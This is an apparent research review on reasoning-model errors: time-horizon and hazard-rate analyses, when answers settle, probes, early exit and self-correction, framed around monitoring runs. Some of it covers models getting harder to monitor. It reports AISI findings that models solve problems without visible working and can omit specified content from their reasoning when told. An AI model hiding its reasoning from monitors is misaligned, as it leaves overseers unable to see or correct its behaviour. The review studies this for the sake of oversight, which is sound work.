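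Reasoning models did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, may have weakened the tendency to continue the context. Or the model may have treated each turn as a new problem because it no longer saw its reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models without thinking, which gives some support to the second explanation. Prompting them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. For interruptions, this favours removing earlier turns over adding a warning, because a warning leaves the errors in the context.

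The experiment shows that a constant, independent error rate poorly describes models without reasoning training, and that such training can remove one cause of the decline. It does not measure recovery, because it counted a single mistake as failure even if the model later corrected it.

### A half-life for agents

The most detailed data on how agents' success falls with task length come from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and has agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

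Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's original data, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while a constant rate predicts 44 minutes for the latter.

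Ord read the exponential fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a constant failure rate is compatible with any constant recovery rate. In the three-state example, the model corrects four out of five errors, and the survival curve is still almost exactly exponential.

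Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, has an extra parameter k:

S(t) = exp(−(t / s)ᵏ)

where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Fitted values were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, GPT-5's predicted 80% horizon is 21 minutes, much closer to the measured 25. On this account, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less and less likely to fail in each further minute.

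But the same curve can appear even if no run becomes less likely to fail as it goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the rest. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate that gave 58% at one hour would give 12% at four. The decline slows because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

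Tasks of the same length do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Many failures at the 50% horizon therefore come from tasks where V was low from the start, and these failures provide little evidence about whether errors build up along the way.

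Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if tasks differ in difficulty, neither of the two kinds of horizon curve that analysts usually fit can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task. Repeated runs provide a better test. If the risk per minute is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so an agent should succeed in both one-hour attempts about as often as it succeeds in the single two-hour attempt. If it succeeds in both one-hour attempts more often than that, the later minutes of long tasks must be riskier.

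When Zhao applied the test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. A comparison of runs from different batches suggested that the rate does not fall and may rise for all five frontier models in the older of two data releases, and for three of five in the newer one. In a separate check on the newer release, limited to tasks whose human times came from actual attempts, the result held for none of ten.

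These results also assume that the mix of difficulty does not change with task length, and that a long task is like a short one that continues. Human time may not measure difficulty well enough to support these assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. The failure rate may therefore appear to rise only because longer tasks are harder for an agent than their human times suggest.

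A falling rate of fatal errors would favour close monitoring early in a run, and a rising rate would favour it later. Under a constant rate, the risk in the next minute would not depend on the time already spent. The risk may be higher early on. In the coding runs that Shen and colleagues resampled, the largest drop in V came at a median of 28% of the way through failed runs, whereas a constant rate would put the median fatal error between 34% and 46% on tasks of similar difficulty. But a run may continue long after its fatal error, which would make the error appear earlier as a share of the run.

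### What longer horizons show

The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the half-life model is roughly right, the chance of completing work that takes a human an hour has risen from about 50% to 97%. The exact horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

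This growth refutes the idea that autoregressive models cannot do long tasks, but it is compatible with exponential decay. Sinha and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

At a success rate of s = 50%, raising the per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length H from 69 steps to 693. In their running-total task, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. According to the formula, their error rates per addition were about 0.01% and 0.19%, a difference that a short test would hardly detect.

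A long 50% horizon is also weak evidence of how long a task an agent can complete with high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the half-life model predicts a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts less than a minute and a half. METR does not report 99% horizons, which Ord calls "deeply uncertain", because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

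Horizons also do not show whether models now make fewer errors or correct more of them. An agent that makes an error at 0.2% of steps and never corrects it gets through 200 steps without an uncorrected error about as often as one that errs at 1% of steps and corrects four errors in five. The two would have roughly the same horizon but need different monitors. Any error by the first agent is a reason to interrupt at once, whereas the second agent's monitor has to recognise the one error in five that the agent will not correct.

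## When a model has settled on an answer

Measuring V during a run is rarely practical, since each estimate takes dozens of continuations. Checking whether the model's answer has stopped changing takes less computation. One can cut the reasoning after each sentence and force an answer at each cut. The answer settles at the earliest sentence where that cut and every later one give the same answer as the complete reasoning. If eight cuts give 12, 12, 30, 12, 21, 21, 21 and 21, the answer settles at the fifth sentence.

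Applying this definition requires the whole trace. After the second cut above, 12 looked settled too, and a program monitoring the run live could only have estimated whether that answer would change.

### One large jump

Scalena and colleagues measured settling in the most detail. They tested three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B) on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). After each sentence of a reasoning trace, they ended the reasoning, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and recorded the model's answer. They used the probability of the answer's first token as a measure of the model's confidence.

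In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. Across 3,119 of these traces, the largest rise at a single sentence was a median 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In all three models, the boundary usually came well before the end of the reasoning. It fell after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4, depending on the problem set, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every trace they analysed.

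In many traces, the model made a confident guess before the boundary and later dropped it. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B's traces with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. A reader could not tell from the model's wording which stage it had reached, because sentences opened with "wait" or "but" about as often after the boundary as before it.

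To test whether the later sentences still mattered, the researchers changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to five in either direction. In one version, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted 20% of its numbers, and the original answer survived in 61% of runs. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and the answer survived in 95%. When they corrupted half the numbers instead, survival fell to 27% in the first version and 72% in the second. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the second version left an intact derivation in the context and the first did not. The later text also still had some effect, since corrupting half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

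The claim also depends on which traces the researchers excluded. They dropped every trace on a question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, because their confidence measure could not distinguish them. That last rule affected about 9% of traces on average, but 57% of Gemma 4's traces on AIME 2025.

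The first exclusion removes questions where the model had the answer from the start, and the second should remove most runs that ended wrong. The remaining runs are evidence that when reasoning leads a model to a correct answer it did not already have, the change usually happens at one sentence. They provide little evidence about how a model settles on a wrong answer, which matters more to someone watching for failing runs.

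Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put a "reasoning horizon" much later, at 70% to 85% of the reasoning, but they measured something different. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they corrupted one step, deleted every later step and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. The horizon is the step where this caused the largest fall. But a corrupted late step is also the last thing in the context before the answer, so it is not surprising that late steps did the most harm. Individual results also vary more than the 70% to 85% range, from the fifth of eight steps to the last of 16, and a horizon at the last step leaves no later steps to call redundant.

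### Reading a settled answer from activations

A model forced to answer partway through its reasoning may give an answer that its text does not yet indicate. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this difference in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two large open-weight models. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer with a probe on the activations and with a forced answer. They also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and name an answer only if the text indicated one.

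On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps deliberating in writing although its activations already reveal a confident answer. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had assigned over 90% confidence to the final answer before the reasoning began.

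Boppana and colleagues found that performative reasoning depends on how hard the question is, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family matters more. They may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer without reasoning, which are the questions where Boppana and colleagues saw the largest effect.

"Performative" suggests pretence, which does not describe all of the extra text. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation at 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and at 4.5% of steps in other traces. Such moments therefore tend to accompany real uncertainty, although they did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. In one trace about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified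 the question as being about Python 3 and corrected its answer, so a program that halted the run at 90% confidence would have kept the error.

Forcing an answer after every sentence is too expensive for live use, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the boundary from activations. On MATH-500 problems that they had held back from training, the results varied by model:

| Model | Alarm before the boundary | No alarm | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
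|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16% | 25% | 30% |

On the other three problem sets, the share of early alarms ranged from 0% to 21%. Although the probes were trained only on MATH-500, they transferred fairly well. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found transfer harder. Its readouts recovered the eventual answer well in the conditions they were trained on, but no single direction in the activations worked in every condition.

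A probe can read an answer from activations that the model does not use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Probes could read the carried digits from its activations, but replacing those activations with ones from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 test pairs. Other signals seem to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction associated with the answer from several models' activations, which changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500 and in 55% for a larger DeepSeek model on a logic task.

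In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues found that a model was easier to steer by changing its activations at tokens where it was more uncertain. This suggests that steering works best before a model has committed to an answer. Steering can also make a model commit. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), increasing a model's internal confidence just after it had proposed an answer made it more likely to keep that answer and stop.

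### Why free continuations find answers that forced answers miss

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, cut off models' reasoning on MATH-500 after its first tenth and compared free continuations with forced answers. GPT-OSS-120B reached the correct answer in 92% of its free continuations, but only 22% of its answers were correct when it had to answer at once. On 208 of the 500 problems, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode recovered the answer when it continued freely but missed it when forced to answer.

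In one problem, the correct answer was −50, the sum of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. All eight of Qwen's free continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. In another, f(x) = 2ˣ and the correct answer was 256, the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The forced answer was 4, which is only f(f(1)).

Wang and Zhu conclude that models know the answer before they can say it. A simpler explanation covers much of the gap: as in the binary-digits example, the model does the missing calculation in the rest of its reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) provides the mathematics to make this exact. Let F(k) be the chance that an answer forced at step k is correct. At the end of a run the current answer is the final answer, so F equals V there. V does not change on average from one step to the next, but F can. It follows that

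V(k) − F(k) = the expected total change in F over the rest of the run

For GPT-OSS-120B the difference is 92 − 22 = 70 percentage points, so the rest of the reasoning is expected to raise the accuracy of a forced answer by 70 points. This calculation does not require the answer to have been present at the 10% mark. If the difference is negative, continuing is expected to spoil an answer the model already has.

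Another of Wang and Zhu's results supports the simpler explanation. On MATH-500, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts, with no prefix, came within two points of the accuracy of continuing from prefixes. V was already high before the first token because the models were good at these problems. On GPQA-Diamond, fresh attempts did 14 to 20 points worse than continuing, so the prefixes there probably contained real progress.

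The wording of the demand for an answer also affects the result. Of the 208 forced answers that failed, 59% were seemingly random outputs of one or two characters, and with other wordings the gap ranged from 39 to 94 points. *The Evolution of Thought* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2026) ended the reasoning early but let the model write a reply of any length. In the paper's examples, correct replies after an early cut were often much longer than incorrect ones, because the model had moved the missing reasoning into the reply. A forced answer limited to a few dozen tokens leaves little room for that reasoning.

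Wang and Zhu also report that reasoning past a certain point does harm. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the share of successful continuations fell from 81% at the middle of the trace to 68% near the end. But V should stay level when averaged over all runs, so a fall this large suggests that the continuations ran under different conditions from the original runs. More directly, by looking among failures, they found 29 problems on which Qwen3-8B first reached the correct answer and then replaced it, which shows that such reversals happen.

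A monitor that treated a wrong forced answer at the 10% mark as a sign of failure would have condemned 78% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs.

### Why settling can be abrupt

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, offer a general explanation for such sudden changes. They treat everything a model might write as a mixture of several populations of texts. A feature of the outcome becomes fixed when the text so far fits only some of those populations. The short stretch in which this happens is called a critical window, a term from research on diffusion models, though the theory also applies to autoregressive models.

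Suppose a model must count the handshakes when ten people all shake hands with one another. Under plan A it multiplies 10 by 9 and halves the result, which gives 45. Under plan B it forgets to halve and answers 90. If 80% of its runs follow plan A, then after a text x the share of continuations on plan A is

share of A = 0.8 × P_A(x) / (0.8 × P_A(x) + 0.2 × P_B(x))

where P_A(x) and P_B(x) are the chances that a run on each plan begins with x. Both plans begin by noting that each person shakes nine hands and that 10 × 9 = 90. This text is equally likely under either plan, so the share stays at 80% however long it is. A forced answer at this point would probably be 90, although four continuations in five would go on to halve it.

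Now the model writes "That makes 90 handshakes". If this sentence appears in 90% of runs on plan B and 1% of runs on plan A, the share of A falls from 80% to 0.008 / 0.188, or about 4%. If the model had instead written that this counts every handshake twice, a remark that appears in half of the runs on plan A and only 1% of those on plan B, the share would have risen above 99%. The model settles within one sentence because that sentence is much more likely under one plan than the other. If the plans differed only slightly everywhere, so that each token was 1.1 times as likely under A as under B, the share of A would take about 48 tokens to rise from 50% to 99%.

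The same arithmetic may explain why steering works best early. An intervention that multiplies the odds of plan A by ten raises the plan's share to 91% if it was 50%, but only to 1% if it was 0.1%.

With only two plans, no run can recover on its own. Self-recovery requires a third population of runs, which begin like plan B but in which the model later notices the double counting. These runs look the same as plan B until the correction, so no amount of plan B's text can rule them out. A model can therefore appear from its forced answers to have settled on a wrong answer while V is still well above zero.

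Li and colleagues found that critical windows in language models often coincided with failures on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. But a window alone is a poor sign of an error. In the example, the sentence about double counting settles the answer as abruptly as the mistake does.

### Settled before the first word

Some answers settle before the model has written any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues examined 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, and in 215 of them (41%) the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step onward. Ye and colleagues saw an extreme version in Gemma 2 9B on a logic task that it solved 99% of the time. Corrupting a step of the reasoning made the model favour the correct answer more strongly. The text of such runs contains no transition for a monitor to find, and nobody can interrupt the reasoning before the model has settled.

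These examples involve easy questions or small models, but the range of problems that a model can solve without visible reasoning is growing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for models it had tested earlier. The cause may lie in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing out the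 steps closely tracks improvements at that stage.

The 40-minute figure shows that GPT-6 Astra could settle on an answer early while writing out its reasoning, on much harder problems than before. It does not show that the model actually does this. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That test did not measure how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

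A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt could still detect an answer that settles this early, but for a closed model only the provider can run one.

### Stopping early saves computation

The main use of these signals so far is early exit, in which a program stops the reasoning once the answer has settled and makes the model reply. The table gives results from Scalena and colleagues for GPT-OSS-20B and from Boppana and colleagues for DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy is shown as a share of the model's accuracy with full reasoning.

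| When the program stops the reasoning | Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one sentence that the probe marks as settled | GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 39% | 89% |
| After five such sentences in a row | GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 26% | 98% |
| When the probe is 95% confident | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% | 97% |
| When the probe is 80% confident | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% |

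Other methods need no probe. Wei and colleagues track the rank the model gives to the token that would end its reasoning. That rank rises sharply around the time the final answer first appears, and stopping there cut token use by up to 44% on AIME and GPQA with no loss of accuracy. Wang and Zhu's method stops the reasoning when enough freely generated continuations reach the same answer. This shortens the wait for an answer but uses three to five times as many tokens in total, because the program has to generate all the continuations.

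Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained models to stop sooner by withholding the reward from attempts that a probe scored as continuing after the answer was available. On 131 programming problems, the share of attempts that the probe flagged fell from 27% to 8%. The final model solved 18% of the problems, compared with 21% for a model trained without this filter. The difference is about four problems, which is too small to mean much.

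Detecting when a model has settled on an answer does not catch errors. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a perfect detector stops every run exactly when its answer settles. The program still gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong, only sooner. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* found that the internal signal of commitment tracks the model's eventual answer even when that answer is wrong. Parekh and Goyal's training labels cannot represent commitment to a wrong answer, because they define commitment as the first point at which a forced answer is correct. A run that never reaches a correct answer therefore counts as uncommitted. An imperfect detector can also add errors by stopping runs like the Python example, in which the model was about to correct itself.

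Knowing when an answer has settled can still help decide when to check it. An earlier check may reject a guess the model would have dropped anyway, and once the answer has settled, further reasoning mostly uses up tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, rejecting a wrong answer as soon as the model settled on it would save roughly a third to a half of the reasoning. The checker would need other evidence that the answer was wrong, either from testing the answer or from signals that distinguish wrong answers from right ones. This approach also assumes that a run has a single answer to check, but an agent that edits files and sends messages often doesn't have one.

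## What models correct without help

A model that has settled on a wrong answer may still correct it, but it must notice that something is wrong, locate the error and keep it from influencing the new answer. It can do one of these without managing the next. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction, between detecting that a solution is wrong, finding the first wrong step and producing a corrected solution. In the invented trace about seating six people at a round table, the model apparently has some doubt at step 6, but it rechecks its subtraction when the mistake was counting the seats as if they were in a row. Even if it had found that mistake, it might have defended it, as it does at step 8.

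### From failed reviews to frequent backtracking

The best-known evidence that models cannot correct themselves comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without outside feedback. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

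Earlier studies had found gains because they ended the review as soon as the answer was correct, so a model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge their own reasoning.

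Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, and these models often backtrack, abandoning a line of reasoning and resuming from an earlier point. This is consistent with the 2023 result, which concerned models without such training reviewing finished answers. Most newer tests plant an error or a bad opening in the model's own text and let the model continue from there. Few providers of closed models allow this.

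### Errors planted in the model's own text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The simplest errors were statements such as "1 + 1 = 3". A model that corrects the user's error has the knowledge it needs, so if it leaves the same error in its own text, ignorance is not the reason. Tsui measures this with a "blind spot":

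blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, and was small or negative in reasoning models. A model with no blind spot can still fail to correct errors. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had a blind spot of only 0.5% on mathematical solutions that contained real mistakes by a language model, but it reached the right answer only about 49% of the time in both conditions.

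The blind spot also explains only some of the errors that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They may not have known how to correct the rest.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined which planted errors spread. They took questions a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Google's Gemma 2 9B followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Task difficulty mattered far more than the type of error. Altering a number or an operation misled the model 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic but 64.5% of the time on harder multistep arithmetic. A reasoning-trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,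 followed planted errors less often. These figures probably overstate how often models recover, because they cover only questions the model had already solved.

Recovery from natural errors looks much rarer, at least in models without reasoning training. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four such models, with 7 to 15 billion parameters, attempt mathematics problems that each model solved only some of the time. A judge, Claude Opus 5.5, looked for the first error in each run and found one in 2,017 runs. Only 231 of these, or 11%, still ended with the right answer, compared with 53% of all runs on these problems. The 11% is in effect an average of V just after the first error. It may be somewhat low, because the judge knew the correct answers and may have searched less thoroughly for errors in runs that ended correctly.

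These models rarely showed signs of having detected the error. Theron made them state after each step how confident they were that the solution was still on track, and at the first error their average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%, depending on the model. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished sound from faulty reasoning with an AUROC of at most 0.561. Yet when Theron replaced the stated figure with 10%, the share of errors the models corrected was 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points higher than with a figure of 95%. They could therefore correct some errors that they had not detected. Placing the 10% figure after correct steps lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points.

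### Bad beginnings

A run can also start badly without containing a definite error. In *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models on AIME 2024. For each model, they took ten wrong responses to problems that it sometimes solved, kept the first 15% of each and generated 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the models started from scratch. Luo and colleagues call this the prefix dominance trap and conclude that self-correction is much weaker than people had thought.

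Some drop was inevitable, because the openings came from failed runs, in which V falls on average. An opening appears among failed runs in proportion to 1 − V. If V₀ is the chance of success from nothing and Var(V) is the variance of V across openings, then

average V after the opening of a failed run = V₀ − Var(V) / (1 − V₀)

With V₀ at 0.6, a drop of 0.2 requires a variance of 0.08, or a standard deviation of about 0.28. The openings of successful runs would then raise the average to 0.6 + 0.08/0.6, or about 0.73. The experiment therefore shows that the first 15% of the reasoning has a large effect on the outcome. It doesn't show how often a model fails to correct an error, since some of the openings may contain none. After the drop in this example, V would still be 0.4, far from a point of no return.

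The models could often use a better idea when given one. Luo and colleagues let parallel runs exchange short summaries of their progress, which narrowed the gap for a 14-billion-parameter model from 19.9 points to 7.8.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether models could recognise unhelpful reasoning and whether they could recover from it. They used four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and flawed reasoning about the right question. When they asked models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to judge these texts, the larger ones recognised unrelated reasoning almost perfectly, but all the models struggled with flawed reasoning. The researchers then placed the same texts at the start of the models' own reasoning. Accuracy fell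 for every kind of text, by up to 92% of its original level. When the inserted text was short and unrelated, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after such an opening. In 29 of them, the model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once, but it checked details of the unrelated reasoning and never detected that it was answering the wrong question. Models rarely switch to an unrelated question by themselves, although a web page or tool result could introduce one. The flawed reasoning is closer to a natural error because it came from a smaller model attempting the same problem.

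### Thinking traps

Chen and colleagues studied natural errors in reasoning models. They define a thinking trap as an early wrong commitment that later reflection, checking or new approaches fail to undo. They locate one by splitting the reasoning at paragraph breaks and looking for the first segment with a false assumption, an unjustified leap or an improper simplification that severely restricts what follows. A minor arithmetic slip does not count. In one of their examples, a model wrongly assumed that four points lay on a circle. Its reasoning reached a contradiction, because one of the points was inside the triangle formed by the other three, but attributed it to the problem instead of the assumption.

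Traps appeared in 89% of 484 failed runs by four models. The share fell from 93% for Qwen3-4B to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. Of all traps, 44.4% began in the first fifth of the reasoning.

Their escape probability measures how often a model escapes a trap. They cut a run at several points after the wrong commitment, preferably where the model was questioning it, generated 36 continuations in total, and took the share that reached the right answer. Because this share averages V over several later prefixes, it does not identify a step from which V stays low.

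Chen and colleagues also compared places to cut. The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Cut just before the wrong commitment | Cut later, where the model checks its work | Cut at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

Removing the wrong commitment gave better results in all three models. But 82.5% of GPT-OSS-20B's continuations failed even without it, so many of these runs were unlikely to succeed even before the commitment. The low figures for random cuts suggest that most of those cuts came after the commitment and left it in place.

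The 89% figure is weaker evidence than the cutting experiment because it comes only from failed runs. Even a model that undid nine out of ten wrong commitments could have traps in most of its failed runs. The figure mainly shows that a judge could name an early error in most failed runs.

The judge, a model called GLM-4.7, was also given the correct answer and told to identify exactly one trap, although it could report none. Two people checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 93%, but they reviewed its choices rather than labeling the reasoning themselves. While preparing data to train a detector, Chen and colleagues discarded 406 of 4,680 runs because the judge had reported a trap with no escape even though the final answer was correct. In each of those runs, the judge had either reported a nonexistent trap or missed a recovery. In a separate plot of runs with traps, 823 ended correctly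 and 449 incorrectly, so either models often escape or many of the labels are wrong.

Chen and colleagues used 1,500 problems on which at least one of the four models had failed, and all four had failed on 350 of them. Easier problems would probably lead to fewer traps and more escapes.

Their restart method uses a 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict where a trap begins and how likely the run is to escape it. If escape looks likely, the program leaves the run alone. Otherwise it cuts the text back to the point before the trap and generates a new continuation, with more randomness or a request to rethink everything if escape looks very unlikely. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 4.6 for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 1.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, but fell by 1.4 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The method also used about 31% more tokens than the ordinary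 attempts, so the accuracy comparison was not made at equal token counts.

The gains for GPT-OSS-20B were small because new errors offset many of the corrections. In 1,647 interventions, the method turned 136 wrong answers into right ones and 78 right answers into wrong ones. About three-quarters of the interrupted runs were failing, so the method rescued about 11% of those and ruined about 18% of the succeeding ones. It produced a net gain only because most of the runs it interrupted were failing. With GPT-OSS-120B, fewer runs fail, and the detector found traps in only 56% of the test runs that contained one, compared with 99% for Qwen3-4B.

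Cutting at the right place depends on locating the error, and the detector chose the exact segment for only 29% of the traps it detected. Models locate their own errors better if they write their reasoning as separate thoughts, according to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). Resampling from the last thought the model considered correct gave gains of 20% to 40% when the model could use a checker to find out whether its answer was right, and a net gain without one.

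Models still locate their errors only roughly. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had OLMo-3-7B find the first error in its failed attempts at programming problems, and compared its choices with those of Claude Opus 4.5. Judged against Opus's choices, OLMo cut the attempt too late in about half the cases, which left the error in. When it cut too late, at least one of four new continuations succeeded in 16.3% of cases, compared with 28.7% when it cut at or before the error.

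### Whether "wait" marks a real revision

Reasoning models often introduce a correction with a word such as "wait", which a monitor can easily count. But the word can also appear without a correction, as when a model keeps hedging after its answer has settled. In *FoE* (2026), researchers inserted messages saying that Qwen3-8B's reasoning contained an error. Sometimes the model edited the text but kept reasoning from the original mistake, which they call fake correction. When a model had written several solutions in a row, fake corrections and refusals to correct outnumbered real corrections in the later solutions. A warning may therefore lead a model to revise its text without fixing the mistake.

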